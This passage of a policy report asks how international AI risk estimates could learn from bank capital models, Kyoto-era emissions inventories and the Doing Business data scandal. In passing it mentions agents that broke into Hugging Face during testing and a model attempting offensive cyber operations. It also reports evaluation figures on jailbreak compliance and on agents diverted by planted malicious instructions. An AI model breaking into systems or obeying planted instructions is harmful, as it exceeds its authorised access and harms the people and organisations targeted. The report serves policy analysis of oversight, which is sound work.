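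Estimates for ordinary lending are converging slowly. Between 2015 and 2025, the range covering nearly all banks' average default estimates for companies narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points, according to EBA (2026), but estimates from the middle half of the banks hardly moved. Banks with similar default records over ten years still reported very different estimates, and EBA plans to spend the next few years finding out why. It began a programme to repair the models behind these estimates in 2016 and expected banks to finish most changes by January 2022, but some portfolios will comply only during 2026.

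National supervisors also judged whether the deviations from the benchmark were justified. In several types of lending, they found that about 10–13% of the estimates were too low without good reason, but rarely found that more than 5% were too high. Honest mistakes would more likely be split evenly between the two.

### Lower estimates where they save capital

Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested whether banks that need to raise their capital ratios report lower risk. They used 14,870 large loans that several banks made jointly. Fifteen banks reported their own risk estimates for these loans between 2010 and 2013, so the economists could compare the banks' figures for the same borrower at the same time.

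Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. Low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. The pattern remained after they allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, such as a more relaxed attitude to risk, and it was stronger for privately held companies, which outsiders can check less easily. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans. The study compares banks with one another, so it can't show by itself whose estimates were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold.

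In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could check banks' risk estimates against actual defaults. German banks began moving their loans to the Basel II models in 2007, one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company might therefore have loans from two banks, with the capital requirement depending on the lender's own estimate for only one of the loans. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year.

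For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower where they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. They were also too low in absolute terms. A rough calculation found that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the models, which suggests the banks knew about the risk.

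The understatement was worse for loans that banks issued after the reform. Banks' estimates for loans issued in the year after it understated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than their estimates for loans issued in the year before. When an existing customer's loan moved to the new system, the estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates. The incentive may instead have affected how they built and applied their models, and a supervisor who looked only for altered numbers could have missed the problem.

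Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied trading risk by counting how often a bank's losses exceeded its own value at risk. They found more of these breaches after a bank's equity had fallen. If value at risk is accurately set at the loss a bank should exceed on 1% of days, the bank should have two or three breaches in a year of 250 trading days. The chance of ten or more in a year is below one in a thousand if days are independent, so frequent breaches are strong evidence that a bank has understated its risk.

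All three studies concern companies that gain from a low estimate. A government with a national AI developer to protect could have a similar motive.

### Floors, removals and delays

The Basel Committee agreed its main repair in December 2017. It kept internal models but gave banks less freedom in three ways.

**Limits on inputs.** Regulators set minimum values for some estimates. For ordinary mortgages in the EU, a bank's average estimate of the share of a loan it would lose in a default had to be at least 10%. The new rules lower this to 5%. EBA's comparison with the figures banks use in their accounts, which have no such minimum, shows that many banks would report less than 10% if the rules allowed it.

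Banks can no longer use their own models for shareholdings. For loans to large companies and financial institutions, they may still estimate the chance of default but must use the regulator's figure for the loss if a borrower defaults. Banks have applied this simpler approach to much more lending since the start of 2025, according to EBA data.

A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its approved models and again with the standard method. Under the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), it must use the higher of the model result and the output floor, which is 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard weight for the loans in the earlier example is 100%, the floor is €725 million. The bank's ratio can't rise above 11.0%, even if it lowers its default estimate to 0.25%.

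The floor limits understatement but does not prevent it. The same bank could still lower its estimate from 1% to about 0.55% before reaching the floor, which would raise its ratio from 8.7% to 11.0%. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a low figure for one group of loans can also go unnoticed if the figures for other groups are high.

A floor also needs inputs that banks don't control. The second trading study of 2013 included complex credit contracts for which a standard charge served as a floor. This charge varied even more between banks than the model results did, because the banks put their own default and loss estimates into the standard formula.

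The three jurisdictions have moved at different speeds. The EU began applying the new lending rules in 2025, with a floor that started lower and reaches 72.5% in 2030. It has postponed the trading rules, which the EBA still described as forthcoming in June 2026. The UK postponed its package to January 2027, also with a full floor in 2030. In the United States, the new rules were still a proposal in April 2026. According to the law firm Chapman, they would replace a single 20% weight for loans to American banks with four weights from 30% to 150%, depending on the type of loan and the borrowing bank's condition. Regulators would then distinguish more finely between risks without using the lender's own estimates.

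So none of the three applied the full floor in 2026, nine years after the agreement. BIS also warns that differences in how banks calculate risk weights may still distort comparisons of capital requirements between countries.

### The case for keeping the models

Fixed weights can encourage the risks that regulators want to reduce. If a bank must hold the same capital for loans to a strong company and a weak one, it has a reason to prefer the weak one, which pays more interest. Models can correct this, and the 2013 lending study suggests that models rank borrowers fairly consistently. Behn and colleagues found that German banks using models increased their lending most to companies they considered safe, as regulators had intended. However, the banks also understated risk most for those companies.

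Recent European results are more favourable to the models than the German ones. Banks' average default estimates are now higher than the average default rates of the past ten years in every type of lending that the EBA examined. This is evidence against general understatement, though the estimates may still be too low for a severe recession. Regulation also seems to make estimates more alike. For loans to companies under the advanced approach, the standard deviation of banks' default estimates is 40% of the mean in capital calculations and 74% in accounting. Part of this gap is intentional, since accounting estimates should respond more to current economic conditions.

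The evidence supports limiting and checking banks' models more than abolishing them. But banks used private inputs in a common formula, so their results were not comparable. If two banks both reported a "10% capital ratio", a reader could not tell whether they were equally safe. States that agreed only on a formula for AI risk should expect the same problem with estimates such as "100 expected deaths a year".

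### Banks can check their estimates

Regulators can eventually find out which banks' estimates were wrong, because borrowers default every year. A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated default rate of 1% expects about 100 defaults. If it has 200, its supervisor will ask within a year whether a recession or a bad model caused the difference. Behn and colleagues could calculate the missing €34.7 billion only because they knew how many borrowers had defaulted. Nobody can correct estimates of the risk of AI-enabled pandemics this way, because there is no comparable record of outcomes.

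The output floor is also harder to copy for AI. Bank regulators can use long records of losses to set standard weights for loans, but a standard estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control would itself rest on expert judgement. States could still use such an estimate as a floor, but they would have no record of losses to check it against.

The test portfolios are much easier to copy, because states can compare estimates even if no catastrophe has happened. They could give their national teams the same file on an invented AI model, with its test scores, safeguards and likely users, and ask each team for the expected harm. If the answers ranged from 6 to 20 deaths a year, the spread would be about threefold, as it was for the banks. The teams could then replace one input at a time with a common value, as the Basel Committee did, to find out which assumptions caused the difference.

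## How did greenhouse-gas inventories become comparable?

Governments that report greenhouse-gas emissions have to show how they calculated them, whereas banks could keep the models behind their estimates private. A national inventory is an estimate of how much greenhouse gas human activity in a country adds to the air each year, and how much it removes, for example by growing forests. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, writes the method and describes an inventory as a complete estimate, built up "source-by-source and sink-by-sink". States report under a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC).

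### One line of an inventory

Most entries come from one multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is the amount of something people did in a year. Examples in IPCC (2019) include energy use, metal production and fertiliser use. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. In an invented example, if a country's power stations burn 20 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory entry is 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

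Inventories convert other gases into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne of methane warms the planet more than a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the country's pipelines leak 100,000 tonnes of methane and the agreed factor is 30, the leak counts as 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the two lines add up to 43 million. The factor is partly a convention, because methane breaks down sooner than carbon dioxide and it therefore depends on how many years of warming states choose to count. With a factor of 80, the same leak would count as 8 million tonnes.

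### Default values and national models

The IPCC has improved the method in stages. In 2002 the convention's members invited it to revise its 1996 guidelines, and it produced the 2006 Guidelines. A 2019 update supplements the 2006 text without replacing it, according to IISD (2019).

IPCC (2006) offers three tiers of method for estimating emissions from burning fuel. In tier 1, a state multiplies its own activity data by a default emission factor that the IPCC publishes. In tier 2, it uses factors specific to its own fuels and equipment, and in tier 3, it uses detailed models or measurements from individual plants. The tiers allow a state with no laboratory to report an estimate without preventing others from using better data.

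The guidelines call for the higher tiers mainly where a source makes up a large part of the total or of its trend. In the example above, a 5% error in the coal entry changes the total by 2 million tonnes, as much as an error of two-thirds in the methane entry.

States that change their method recalculate past years as well. If a country had assumed that its coal releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne burned, then found that the correct figure was 1.9 and changed only the latest year, its coal emissions would seem to fall by 5% even though it had burned just as much coal.

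Five principles underlie these rules. An inventory should be transparent (readers can follow the calculation), accurate, consistent from year to year, comparable between countries, and complete. Common tables help most with comparability, because every state puts the same source in the same row. A reader can divide the emissions in a row by the activity to get the factor the state in effect used. If the factor for coal is near 2 for most countries but 1.2 for one, the reader can ask that country why its factor is lower.

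The method also includes a cross-check, which the IPCC calls the Reference Approach. Officials estimate emissions from the country's total fuel supply, then compare the result with the sum of emissions from power stations, factories, vehicles and homes. The supply figure is usually more reliable, so a large gap suggests a mistake in the detailed entries.

### When reviewers could overrule a state

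The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on developed countries' emissions, initially for 2008–2012. This gave states a reason to report low figures, as banks have when a low estimate saves them capital. To counter this, teams of outside experts could replace a state's figure with a deliberately cautious one, as set out in UNFCCC's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005).

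Reviewers could calculate an adjustment only if an entry was missing or departed from the IPCC's method, not because they preferred another approach. A lack of transparency was enough to start the procedure. Reviewers had 25 weeks from the inventory's due date to send the state a list of problems, and the state then had six weeks to reply or correct its figures. Reviewers had eight more weeks to calculate any adjustment, and the state had a final four to comment. If the state still objected, a Compliance Committee decided.

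The team replaced only the faulty part of a calculation where it could. It preferred the tier 1 method with default factors. If that was impossible, it could extend the state's own earlier figures or, as a last resort, use an average from similar countries. It then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor", which grew with the uncertainty of the entry.

| Uncertainty of the entry | Factor for a year under the limit | Factor for the base year |
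|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10–30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30–50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors for the base year are below 1 because Kyoto set each state's limit as a share of its emissions in that year, so an inflated figure would have allowed it to emit more later. If a state failed to report methane from its oil and gas industry and the default method gave 100,000 tonnes, reviewers would enter 137,000 tonnes for a year when the limit applied, but only 73,000 for the base year. Either way, the state would have done better to file a sound estimate of its own. It could replace the 137,000 later if reviewers accepted its new figure, but an adjustment to the base year became permanent once it had been used to set the state's limit.

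Reviewers sometimes needed confidential data. An early UNFCCC text asked officials to find ways to give experts access to it when they were working outside both the country under review and the secretariat's office. Governments that want foreign experts to check an AI risk estimate would face the same problem with far more dangerous files.

### Wider reporting, weaker review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 also covers developing countries, but each state sets its own target, so reviewers have no common limit to protect and no power to substitute their own figures. UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) says that reviewers assess each report, identify progress and gaps in capacity, and help the state do better next time. States then present their reports to one another. The committee that pursues missing reports describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive",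 according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024. In *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, Moosmann (2025) counted 86 submitted on time.

| States | Had to file? | Filed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly developed states with long reporting experience | Yes | 33 of 43 |
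| Most developing countries | Yes | 40 of 77 |
| Least developed countries and small island states | At their discretion | 13 of 75 |

Of the 120 states with a deadline, 73 (61%) met it. Moosmann suggests that some of the rest lacked resources or were waiting for official approval. Others may have struggled with the reporting software, which the secretariat was still changing in December 2024. Seventeen developing countries used a rule that let them leave out emissions projections.

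The delay did less harm than the count suggests, because large emitters were well represented. By mid-April 2025 just over 100 states had filed, and UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) puts their share of 2020 emissions at about 75%. In November 2026 the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, put the number of reports at 137, according to PINA's *Climate transparency shows progress but global action falls short* (2026). States failed to agree on a broader "pact" at that month's climate talks in Antalya, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports, but three had already filed their second reports, which were due at the end of the year. States have evidently been able to keep comparing emissions while disagreeing about what to do.

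### The missing American inventory

The United States used to exceed the minimum requirements. In April 2025, its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to publish the annual inventory for the first time in nearly thirty years. CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* reports that the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom-of-information request and released it. A year later, EDF (2026) wrote that EPA did not appear to have started on the next one.

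The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program. A month later, it gave notice that it was also leaving the UNFCCC. That withdrawal does not take effect until 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026), so it still had a duty to report when the 2026 deadline passed. The president has also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, which writes the inventory method (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026).

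Because EPA's inventory methods were public, another institution could use them when the agency stopped tracking emissions. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*, reports that the University of Maryland used them to publish a US inventory on 15 April 2026. Outsiders also need data, and EPA may collect less of it. About 8,200 large emitters have had to report to the agency each year, but in September 2025 it proposed ending the requirement for 46 source categories, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). EPA produced inventories before the reporting programme existed, so future inventories would probably still be possible without it, but cruder.

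No university could do the same for tests of unreleased AI models. If CAISI stopped testing them, outsiders who knew its method would still lack access to the models.

### Methane and forests

Kyoto's conservativeness factors also show where inventories are weakest. Carbon dioxide from power stations is in the most certain band, because a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much carbon dioxide it emits when burned. Methane from oil and gas is in the least certain band, where uncertainty exceeds 100%. A few faulty valves can release more methane than hundreds of sound ones, so an official who multiplies the number of wells by an average factor may badly underestimate the total. Satellites can detect some of the largest leaks, which gives outsiders a way to challenge the official figure.

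The yearly growth of forests is also in the least certain band, partly because definitions differ. States generally count the carbon that their managed forests absorb as the result of human action. In global models, some of the same growth is classed as the result of natural processes or of the extra carbon dioxide in the air. National totals can therefore add up to less than the models' estimate of human emissions, even if everyone has measured the trees correctly. This disagreement about the baseline has persisted despite decades of common guidelines.

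### What AI risk estimates could borrow

An estimate of AI risk can have the same form as a line in an inventory, with attempted attacks as the activity and expected harm per attempt as the factor. The tiers would then apply quite naturally to AI risk, at least for a threat such as ransomware.

| Tier | Greenhouse gases | Possible version for ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default factor for each fuel | Agreed default ranges for success rates and damage |
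| 2 | Factors for the country's own fuels and equipment | National data on incidents and losses |
| 3 | Detailed models or plant measurements | A full national risk model, with uplift studies and expert panels |

Default values look like the most useful of these practices to borrow, because they would let a government without weapons specialists enter an estimate instead of leaving a blank. The IPCC could wait until 2019 to update its 2006 Guidelines because the carbon content of a tonne of coal stays about the same. But an attack's chance of success changes much faster, so AI defaults would have to be conditional ranges tied to test results, like those the UN panel could publish.

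The rule that larger sources get more detailed methods needs more care when applied to AI. An inventory compiler can tell from a rough calculation that coal matters more than pipeline leaks. An AI assessor who guesses that the risk from loss of control is negligible would assign it the crudest method, and might then never collect the evidence that could show the guess was wrong. It would be safer to reserve the most detailed methods for threats with large upper estimates, even if their central estimates are small.

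Outside experts could review each state's estimate much as they reviewed inventories under Kyoto, checking whether the state had followed the agreed method and documented its inputs. But the review would need to be faster. Kyoto's steps took up to 43 weeks, or about ten months, and CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. At Kyoto's pace, an open-weight model might match the reviewed one before the review was finished.

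Conservative adjustment would give states a reason to document their estimates, because a missing estimate would count against them more than an honest one. But copying Kyoto's formula would be a mistake. Its factors correspond to the 75th percentile of the uncertainty range, so the true value should be higher only a quarter of the time. This is cautious when the range is narrow, but it can understate the expected harm when the range is wide. Suppose experts are 90% confident that a successful biological attack would kill between 100 and 100,000 people. If the range has the skewed (log-normal) shape that the Kyoto rules assume, the 75th percentile is about 13,000 deaths, but the average is about 29,000 because the rare worst cases pull it up. A reviewer who used the "conservative" figure would understate the expected harm by more than half. For threats like this, reviewers would need to use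 at least the average.

A rough common method was enough for states to begin negotiating emission limits, but they had to agree how to deal with bad figures before the limits took effect. The 1992 convention required inventories without setting binding national limits, so by the time governments negotiated Kyoto's limits in 1997, they had some experience of reporting and a common set of guidelines from the year before. They formally adopted the rules for adjusting bad figures only in 2005, three years before the first year under the limits.

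### No atmosphere to measure

Scientists can check the emissions that states report against the measured increase in carbon dioxide and methane in the air, after allowing for what oceans and land absorb. These measurements would reveal a large source of methane even if every state left it out. Independent groups also compile their own estimates. Climate TRACE (2026), for example, put global emissions in the first half of 2026 at 29.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. These checks are better for testing the world total than for tracing an error to one country, and they depend on instruments that need funding. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya talks, expressed concern about threats to long-term observation networks, including satellites.

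Nothing similar would happen if every state left out the same route to an AI catastrophe. Reviewers could confirm that a state had used the agreed default correctly, but not that the default was right. Cybercrime is a partial exception, because insurers' claims and police reports provide an independent but incomplete record of losses. States could add up their separate ransomware estimates and use that record to check whether the total is plausible, much as inventory compilers use total fuel supply.

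## How could a state bend a shared method to its advantage?

A state with leading AI developers gains from low estimates for their models, because the developers can release them sooner and spend less on safeguards. Any state can gain from a high estimate for a rival's model, because the estimate gives it a reason to restrict that model. A state without frontier AI may want high estimates for all models, since a general slowdown would give it time to catch up.

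States' interests are often mixed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that if the United States restricts Chinese models, Britain should not follow, because a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford American prices. A government in that position has a reason to prefer low risk estimates for Chinese open-weight models, whatever estimates it prefers for American ones.

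High estimates can also serve commercial aims. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt the warning, even though it may well be right. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) introduces a similar American report by describing such "security threats" as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China.

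### Seven levers

| Lever | Step it changes | To lower the estimate for its own model | To raise the estimate for a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which threats enter the sum | Leave out the model's worst threat | Add threats specific to the rival, such as backdoors |
| Baseline | What the assessor subtracts | Compare with existing models | Compare with a world without AI |
| Expert panel | How a score becomes a probability | Nominate sceptics | Nominate people who are already worried |
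| Elicitation | The test score | Use few attempts and a small budget | Use many attempts and a large budget |
| Disclosure | The evidence other states see | Publish reassuring results | Publish alarming results |
| Exemptions | Which models count | Classify a model as military or internal | Allow the rival no exemption |
| Timing | Which version and which date | Test an early, weaker version | Publish before the developer can fix a flaw |

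A state could choose whichever baseline favours its own developers. In the earlier pathogen example, a new model adds 20 expected deaths a year compared with a world that has only the existing models, and 200 compared with a world without AI. A government could report 20 for its own developer's model and 200 for an identical foreign one, and both figures would be correct.

A state could pack an expert panel, but how far this moves the result depends on the rule for combining estimates. Suppose ten experts all put a risk at 1%, and a government replaces one of them. If the newcomer says 30%, the arithmetic mean rises to 3.9%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only about 1.5%. If the newcomer says one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely falls, to 0.9%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.4%. A state that wants high estimates would therefore do better with the arithmetic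 mean, and a state that wants low ones would do better with the geometric mean of the odds.

**Elicitation.** British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 show how much results depend on test conditions. According to The Decoder, the testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, which then scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, quotes another finding from the same assessment, that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A government could cite the first result to argue that American models are more dangerous, or the second to argue that Kimi K3 is.

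**Exemptions.** Anterola and colleagues treat a model that stays inside the company as adding almost no risk of misuse. That is reasonable when considering misuse by criminals who can't get access, but an internal model can still cause harm outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at OpenAI. If a method exempted internal models, a developer could run its most dangerous system for months without adding to its country's total estimated risk.

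A state could use the timing of an estimate to its advantage. According to Huxiu, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese AI release. That could give users an early warning, but three days is too short for an uplift study or a new expert panel, so the first figure would depend on whichever tests are quickest. If that figure shaped policy, a later correction might come too late to matter.

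### Writing the bias into the method

A state can also get the result it wants by negotiating a favourable rule, which it can then follow exactly without hiding anything.

The treatment of open weights is a likely target. The leading American models have private weights, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs. Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimate by 2 for open weights, but no measurements support that factor. If American negotiators raised it to 4, the estimate for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would double from $135.8 billion to $271.6 billion a year, while estimates for closed models would stay the same. Chinese negotiators could argue for a factor of 1 with about as much evidence.

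States could reduce this problem by agreeing on rules that take effect a few years later, because they can't be sure who will benefit by then. The delay would help with rules that favour whoever is ahead, but it would help less with rules on open weights if the two countries' developers kept their current release practices.

### What went wrong with the Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. In 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how staff came to alter some of the data. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

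China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition put China 85th. The Bank was trying to raise capital from its member governments at the time, and China's support mattered.

A manager had already approved the final report for printing when senior staff began looking for ways to improve China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. The team also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but dropped the idea because the same rule would have raised other countries too.

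The team's leaders then looked for data points that they could plausibly question, and changed three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which gave the team a justification. No other country had the same law, so the change would not affect any other country's score. China finished 78th again. Niepelt, in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, quotes Georgieva as saying she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

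Jordan led the draft list of most-improved countries in the 2020 edition. The inquiry found that Simeon Djankov, a director at the Bank, told the team to move it out of first place. An employee went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the index measured. One change concerned a tax that the United Arab Emirates also had, so the team had to alter that country's data as well.

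Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the businesspeople who supplied the data. The team stopped counting three of the country's reforms, which lowered its score, although the team's own check had confirmed most of the data. Djankov also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, though it lowered many other countries' scores too. He said the new method was more accurate, and he denied any role in revising the 2018 edition.

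Machen and colleagues attributed the pressure to managers inside the Bank, some of whom wanted to please important members. They did not accuse any government of improper conduct. Managers of a neutral secretariat for AI risk could also want to please important members, particularly if the secretariat depended on the leading AI powers for money or access to models.

Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the Bank had published China's altered rank. Many had feared retaliation, and they did not approach management until Djankov had left. The World Bank (2021) ended the index on 16 September 2021, stating that trust in its research was "vital". Countries whose scores had not been altered also lost their rankings.

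### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, as the White House's AI Action Plan had directed. In the first, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

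Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation industrial policy presented as security research. He develops uncensored models himself, so he has an interest in the matter. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributes this to less spending on safety training. His main objections concern what CAISI chose to measure:

- Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks.
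- CAISI left out open models such as Llama, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak.
- It tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but not the American government's.

The second objection is only partly right, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, has open weights. Keeping questions private also keeps them out of training data. The third objection is stronger, because a model could lose marks for repeating Beijing's claims but not Washington's, so the choice of test favoured American models.

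The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was less open to this criticism. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not support the claim of American dominance. But the result still depended on how CAISI weighted the tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test (97% against 100%) but scored far lower on a cyber test (32% against 71%). CAISI gave five fields equal weight, and a state that wanted a longer or shorter gap could have argued for different weights.

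The US government's choices about what to publish have since become a larger concern than its testing methods. After the reported order to stop publishing CAISI's results, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre continue, partly because its work had helped American developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI published again in July, but only about Chinese models. This is consistent with selective disclosure, but also with the Action Plan's instructions and a wish to protect unreleased American systems.

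Khanna complained in August that recent evaluations had omitted results on Chinese censorship, which the Action Plan had also asked for. So not all the omissions favoured the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had a new name, no permanent head and no new publications. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the findings, as managers did at the World Bank, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

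### When would honesty pay?

In the simplest case, a state does better by reporting honestly if

G < p × F

where G is its gain from misreporting, p is the chance that others detect it, and F is the penalty. If a false estimate is worth $10 billion and the penalty is $20 billion, the chance of detection has to be above 50%.

Reviewers may also accuse an honest state by mistake. If the chance of that is q, an honest state faces an expected penalty of q × F, and the condition becomes G < (p − q) × F. When reviewers can't tell manipulation from ordinary disagreement, p and q are equal and no penalty is large enough to deter manipulation.

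A penalty would have to be large to deter a government from understating the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a government knows that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% but reports 0.1%, and other states agree to penalise it if a disaster happens within ten years. The chance of a disaster in that time is about 9.6% if the true yearly risk is 1%, and about 1.0% if the reported figure is correct. The difference is 8.6 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be nearly twelve times the gain from under-reporting to deter it. The penalty would also come after the disaster, when a different government might be in power.

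Reviewers therefore have to look for manipulation in the inputs, where a state can make several small changes instead of one large one. If a state lowers six inputs by a fifth each (the number of attacks, the harm per attack and the chance of passing each of four stages), the estimated total harm falls by 74%. Honest experts often disagree by more than a fifth about any one of these numbers, so reviewers would have a better chance of noticing that all six are off in the same direction.

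### Testing the defences

Another state, preferably one that would gain from finding a mistake, can repeat the test. But if the samples are small, the first state can blame a discrepancy on chance. If a model's true success rate is 60%, an honest tester who makes ten attempts has about a one-in-six chance of seeing four or fewer successes. With a hundred attempts, seeing forty or fewer by chance would be almost impossible.

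Repeat tests are also better at exposing false claims about open-weight models than about closed ones. Any capable institute can check whether Washington has exaggerated the abilities of a Chinese open-weight model, but not whether it has understated those of a closed American one. Even Britain's institute, whose technical credibility Chatham House stresses, depends on American companies for access to their closed models.

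Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers replaced missing figures with conservative default values. The same rule for AI would reduce what a state gains by withholding evidence. In Anterola and colleagues' example, a government that kept the evidence on its developer's safety filters secret would have to report $67.9 billion of added harm instead of $39.3 billion. The default should count against whoever holds the evidence. Otherwise a state could raise the estimate for a rival's model by withholding its own intelligence on how attackers use it.

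Machen and colleagues recommended letting outside researchers see the index's underlying data. For AI, publishing the code and inputs would expose arithmetic errors and sudden changes in an input, but not a false count of terrorist groups. Testers could keep their questions private during the test by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of them beforehand, then release the questions after retiring the test to prove that nobody had swapped them. Governments would have to agree to publish, and the White House has kept even its testing framework secret.

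Rotating reviewers makes it harder for a government to cultivate a particular one, but short appointments can make reviewers easier to pressure. At the World Bank, the fear of retaliation was strongest among staff on short-term contracts, some of whom could have lost their right to stay in the United States. It would be safer to give each reviewer a single term that nobody can renew or cut short, paid for by a body that none of the reviewed states controls. There may be too few specialists in biological weapons to rotate them often.

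States could commit to the scenarios, baseline, test budget and combining rule before anyone sees a result. This would have blocked the World Bank's search for a formula that suited China, and it would make later departures from the method easy to spot. The commitment has to be in writing. World Bank staff believed that they should never announce and apply a new method in the same cycle, but when Djankov did so, none of them could point to a document that prohibited it.

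AI changes too quickly for states to freeze a method for long, so they would need a procedure for updating it. CAISI provided a small example in December 2025, when it enlarged its set of questions about censorship. It warned that the new scores were not comparable with the earlier ones and reported scores for two older DeepSeek models on the new questions. States could likewise calculate each estimate with both the old and new methods for one round, so everyone could see who benefited from the change.

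## Does a shared method reduce disagreement or move it into the inputs?

Even if no state bent the method, honest assessors could disagree about the numbers to put into it.

Optimists expect a shared method to shrink such disagreements. If two governments report 60 and 1,200 expected deaths a year from unrelated calculations, neither can tell why their figures differ. They may not be estimating the same event, in which case no evidence could resolve the disagreement. If they use the same formula, they may find that they differ only on the number of attackers, and they can look for evidence about that.

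Pessimists reply that a formula can't produce a risk estimate until someone supplies the inputs, and people will find inputs plausible when they fit how likely they already think a catastrophe is. Both sides can therefore accept the formula and still reach their old totals. Interested parties can also use an agreed formula to work out which input to change, as the banks with too little capital seem to have done.

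Researchers have tested these views by giving several teams the same problem and comparing their answers.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an exercise on chemical accidents from 1988 to 1990, with 11 teams from several EU countries. Their results differed very widely, but the organisers couldn't trace the causes in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore ran a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, from 1998 to 2001.

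*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams' risk analyses of the same ammonia store. The teams came from six countries and included Britain's safety regulator. They visited the plant, received the same documents and agreed on 11 accident scenarios. Six of them estimated how often each accident would happen. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, their estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years.

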